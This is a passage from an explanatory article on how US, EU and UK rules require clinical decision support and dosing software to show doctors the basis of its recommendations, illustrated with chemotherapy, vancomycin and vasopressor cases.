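With a target of 5 and a filtration rate of 60 mL/min, she gets 425 mg. If that rate was measured before her surgery and is now 40, she should get 325 mg, so the recommended dose is 31% too high. The schedule may also be wrong for her, because she repairs watches and paclitaxel can damage the nerves in the fingers. In MITO-7, a trial published in 2014, smaller weekly doses of both drugs controlled ovarian cancer for about as long as the three-weekly schedule. Moderate or worse nerve damage occurred in 6% of patients on the weekly schedule and 17% on the three-weekly one.

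| Premise | Vasopressor tonight | Chemotherapy on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The advice may be wrong | Yes, but the drug wears off within minutes | Yes, and nobody can take the drug back |
| 2. The sources show the error | Hardly, because the fault is at the bedside | Yes, in the date of the kidney test and in the trial |
| 3. There is time to find it | About a minute | Several days, with help from a pharmacist |
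| 4. The doctor must justify the choice | To his family, probably afterwards | To the patient, before she consents |

For the vasopressor, the argument supports showing the doctor very little. The doctor needs the current infusion rate and the blood pressure with the time it was measured, and will learn more from looking at the sensor than from opening a link. The intensive care unit should have examined the tool's training data and the trials behind its blood pressure target before installing the tool.

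Every premise of the argument holds for the chemotherapy. The kidney result and its date should appear beside the dose, where both the oncologist and the pharmacist will see them. The trial should be one click away, and the oncologist should open it before the appointment, because the patient can't ask for the weekly schedule if nobody tells her it exists.

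## What regulators require developers to disclose

US law treats the chemotherapy tool and the vasopressor tool differently, for much the same reasons. Software that recommends treatment can count as a medical device, and its developer may then need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some decision support tools. To qualify, a tool has to meet all four of these criteria:

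- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from sensors or laboratory instruments, or patterns in those signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results, clinical studies or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, or supports them, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It enables those professionals to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

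The independent review criterion makes traceability a legal matter. The law leaves it to doctors to check the basis of a tool's advice, but the FDA can regulate the tool if they can't do so for themselves.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it applies the criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. The only change was a minor correction, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the text by the consulting firm Innolitics. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

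### What the FDA wants clinicians to see

The table lists what the FDA recommends showing, with invented entries for the vancomycin tool.

| What to show | Vancomycin tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Dosing for hospital adults, by pharmacists and doctors |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Measured weight in kilograms; actual times of doses and blood samples |
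| General method, in plain language | A population pharmacokinetic model, updated with drug levels |
| Data behind the method | Age, sex and kidney function of the patients in the model, and where they were treated |
| Results of validation studies | Size of the prediction errors, and groups in which nobody has tested the model |
| This patient's information, including anything missing or unexpected | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL; no height recorded |

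Only the last row concerns the individual patient, so a developer can put the information in the other rows in a manual. The FDA also suggests showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's values to a guideline's criteria, and identifying the guideline by date or version. It wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, to avoid overload. All of this also applies to proprietary software.

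The general list doesn't mention the date of each input, although one of the FDA's examples includes it. That example is a tool for patients with chronic lung disease that uses their average daily step count and identifies when the steps were measured. A date matters much more for creatinine than for a step count, but a developer who displayed "creatinine 1.6" without one could probably still claim to have followed the list.

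The legal standard also concerns only what the developer intended the software to make possible. It doesn't require anyone to open the sources or use them to catch errors. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design allows independent review. These tests should include wrong recommendations, because even the physicians who had to rate every passage CORA cited often thought a passage supported a wrong answer.

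### The chemotherapy list

One of the FDA's examples of an exempt tool recommends chemotherapy drugs in order of priority. The software takes the patient's diagnosis and demographics from the record, searches a database of clinical studies, and ranks the drugs approved for that cancer by the outcomes in those studies. For the 66-year-old woman with ovarian cancer, her oncologist would need to be able to see:

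- which clinicians and patients the tool is for, in a decision that isn't urgent and that the clinician has the training to assess
- the inputs, which here are ovarian cancer, her age and her sex
- how the developer chose the studies, the full reports the tool relied on, and a short summary of each study's strength (number of patients, outcomes measured, whether it was randomised, and what it compared)
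- why the drugs are in that order, which studies match her most closely, and the warnings and contraindications on the current drug labels

This is a demanding list, and it would help her. If the software ranked the drugs by survival, the study summaries would show that, and her oncologist would know that the ranking didn't account for nerve damage, which matters to her because she repairs watches.

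The list wouldn't help with her dose, because the tool in the example chooses drugs and doesn't use her kidney test. A screen could meet every item on the list while a separate calculator, using the kidney test from before her surgery, calculated a carboplatin dose that was 31% too high.

The FDA pairs this example with a nearly identical tool that it would regulate as a device. The second tool ranks treatments for depression by outcomes in clinical studies. Its users, patients and inputs are clearly identified, and the decision isn't urgent. It isn't exempt because it doesn't make the full study reports available, and doesn't identify the studies closest to the patient or other considerations such as the label's warnings. So a tool can lose its exemption solely because it doesn't provide access to its sources.

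A tool that has only abstracts may not satisfy the FDA, and even a link to the full paper may not be enough if the clinician has no subscription. In the chemotherapy example, the FDA wants the reports "clearly identified", which such a link achieves, but it faults the depression tool for not making the reports available.

A model trained on patient records may have no studies to link to. The closest example is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Despite the size of the dataset, the FDA would regulate the tool because its developer doesn't adequately disclose three things: what the tool reads from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent and whom they covered, and which variables most influenced the recommendation. A feature attribution chart might supply the last of these, but such charts are difficult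 to interpret.

### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the independent review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything and automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently. A tool that recommends doubling norepinephrine for a man in septic shock would not be exempt, however good its links were. The guidance gives the example of a tool that uses a patient's level of digoxin, a heart drug, to assess the risk of poisoning and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk. The FDA would regulate this tool as a device.

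This seems right for the man in shock, but the same software can be used for both urgent and non-urgent decisions. A patient with sepsis may need a first dose of vancomycin within the hour, but the next day a pharmacist can take most of the morning to adjust the dose. None of the FDA's examples covers software used in both situations.

Under the FDA's criteria, software that lists several treatments, ranked or not, can qualify as supporting a professional's judgment, but software that gives one specific treatment does not. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This exception is FDA policy rather than part of the Act, so the FDA could withdraw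 it without a change in the law.

### Where a calculated dose fits

Only one of the FDA's examples is a tool that calculates a drug dose. It helps people with diabetes work out their own insulin dose from the carbohydrates they eat, their blood glucose and the exercise they expect to do. The FDA would regulate it because its user is a patient and the decision is urgent. Neither reason applies when a pharmacist uses a tool to plan the next day's vancomycin dose.

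The pharmacist's tool is hard to classify. "750 mg every 24 hours" looks like a specific treatment output, and it isn't obviously the only appropriate one, since 1,500 mg every 48 hours gives the same average exposure. A developer could show several regimens with the predicted exposure for each, which would look more like a list of options. But a list can make wrong advice more persuasive, as it seemed to for the radiologists who used GPT-4, so a display designed to qualify for the exemption could be worse than a single recommendation.

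It can also be unclear whether dosing software that uses repeated blood tests is a device. The FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device. This category includes a tool that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of troponin tests over 24 hours. Yet the FDA exempts a tool that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a set of routine blood tests that includes creatinine, and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. A program that fits four vancomycin levels from four days could resemble either. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, but this doesn't settle the matter for a vendor. A hospital buying dosing software should ask the vendor whether it regards the product as a device, and why.

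### The rise and fall of the source attributes

A different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), set the rules on describing a tool as a whole. ONC certifies electronic record software, and more than 96% of US hospitals rely on certified products for care, according to its *HTI-1 Final Rule*. In 2012, ONC began requiring this software to show the source or bibliographic citation behind its decision support.

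ONC expanded that duty in January 2024 with its HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 source attributes available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

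Tools based on published evidence had a shorter list of required disclosures. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, the list kept four older items (the citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release and revision dates) and added whether the tool used demographic, social or health status data. Developers could display this information directly or put it behind a link.

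In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later the agency proposed abolishing them. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed version of a rule called HTI-5, gave these reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care.
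- ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the requirement had improved care.
- The agency had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better prediction of sepsis, and it now understood that the benefits it had forecast weren't appearing.
- Other technology companies sold similar tools without the same duties.
- Developers considered the requirements a burden on innovation, and a January 2025 executive order called for removing barriers to AI.

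The complaint about unequal treatment is fair. If a hospital bought one dosing tool with its record system and another from a separate company, the certification duties would apply only to the first. The evidence about use of the attributes is much weaker. It came largely from the developers who had to pay for compliance, and the attributes had existed for less than a year, so there had been little time to study them.

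A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the attributes were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. This is a good objection because the number of doctors who open the attributes doesn't measure their value to the committee that chooses the tool.

ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the attributes, arguing that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. However, Nonalgorithmic notes that the FDA does no device review of tools that qualify for the Cures Act exemption, so only the discrimination rule is left for many tools built into record systems.

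In other respects, the final rule cut less than the proposal. ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It removed 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The government's estimate of about $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it doesn't measure the cost of the source attributes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record software developers, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. ONC had cited the association's complaints in the proposal.

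ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The sixtieth day is Sunday 27 December, and Nonalgorithmic gives the effective date as Monday 28 December. The source attributes therefore remain in the regulations until late December.

The 2012 citation requirement appears to end along with the source attributes. ONC proposed removing all of these attributes, for both evidence-based and predictive tools, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the same paragraphs of the regulation as removed in the final version. The proposal kept a requirement that certified software let users select evidence-based tools, including ones that use a patient's medications and allergies. So a developer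 would still have to support a rule that lowers the enoxaparin dose in kidney disease, but certification would no longer require the software to cite the label or guideline behind it. Many developers will presumably keep citing sources, because the feature already exists and pharmacists want it.

### Facts about a product and the basis of one dose

HTI-5 removes a duty to describe products. It doesn't touch the FDA's test of whether a clinician can review a particular recommendation.

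| | Source attributes | FDA's independent review criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the product | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the basis of one patient's recommendation | No, apart from the citation behind a rule | Yes |
| Who has to comply | Developers of certified record software | Developers who want the exemption |
| From 28 December 2026 | Removed | Still in force |

A committee could have learned from the source attributes that a sepsis model was trained on data from patients at one Boston hospital. These attributes were the same for every patient, so removing them changes little at the bedside, but the people who choose the tools lose this information.

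The independent review criterion remains in force because Congress wrote it into the law. Developers must meet it only if they want their software to avoid regulation as a device, so it doesn't give clinicians a general right to see sources. When the FDA does review software as a device, its review doesn't guarantee that the doctor's screen will show where a dose came from.

Hospitals can ask for more in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. For dosing software, a hospital should add the date and origin of each patient value, the name and version of the dosing model, and the version of the label or guideline behind the target. A large hospital system can probably insist on these terms. A small clinic may have to accept the standard contract.

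### The European Union

Unlike US law, EU law doesn't exempt tools whose basis a doctor can review. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least a class IIa device, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A vancomycin calculator would need this assessment even if it showed its sources clearly. Software that only stores documents or retrieves them through a simple search generally isn't a medical device.

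The regulation requires instructions that give the device's purpose, intended patients, performance and remaining risks. These describe the product, as most of the American source attributes do. Some software that was in the lowest class under the previous rules has until 31 December 2028 to comply, provided its developer doesn't change it significantly and it meets certain other conditions.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and relevant information about the training data. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of automation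 bias. The developer of a dosing tool could meet much of this with a good manual, but a hospital could reasonably argue that nobody can interpret a dose without seeing the inputs.

Article 86 lets someone who is significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's third annex, which includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A dosing tool is normally high-risk because of medical device law instead, so a patient harmed by a wrong vancomycin dose usually couldn't rely on Article 86. The right also belongs to the patient, so it wouldn't help a pharmacist who wants to check a dose before giving it.

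Under the original Act, the high-risk duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and by spring 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments supported 2 August 2028. With either date, hospitals can't yet rely on Article 13 when they ask a vendor about a dosing tool. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would leave more of the regulation to device law.

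### The United Kingdom

Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act and regulates medical software under its own device regulations. The most relevant British document on transparency is a set of non-binding principles for devices that use machine learning, which the UK's medicines and devices regulator published with the FDA and Health Canada in June 2024. The three regulators want developers to tell users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. The developer of a pharmacokinetic program could easily follow the principles by showing the equation and the patient's values, but the developer of a neural network could answer that no such logic is available.
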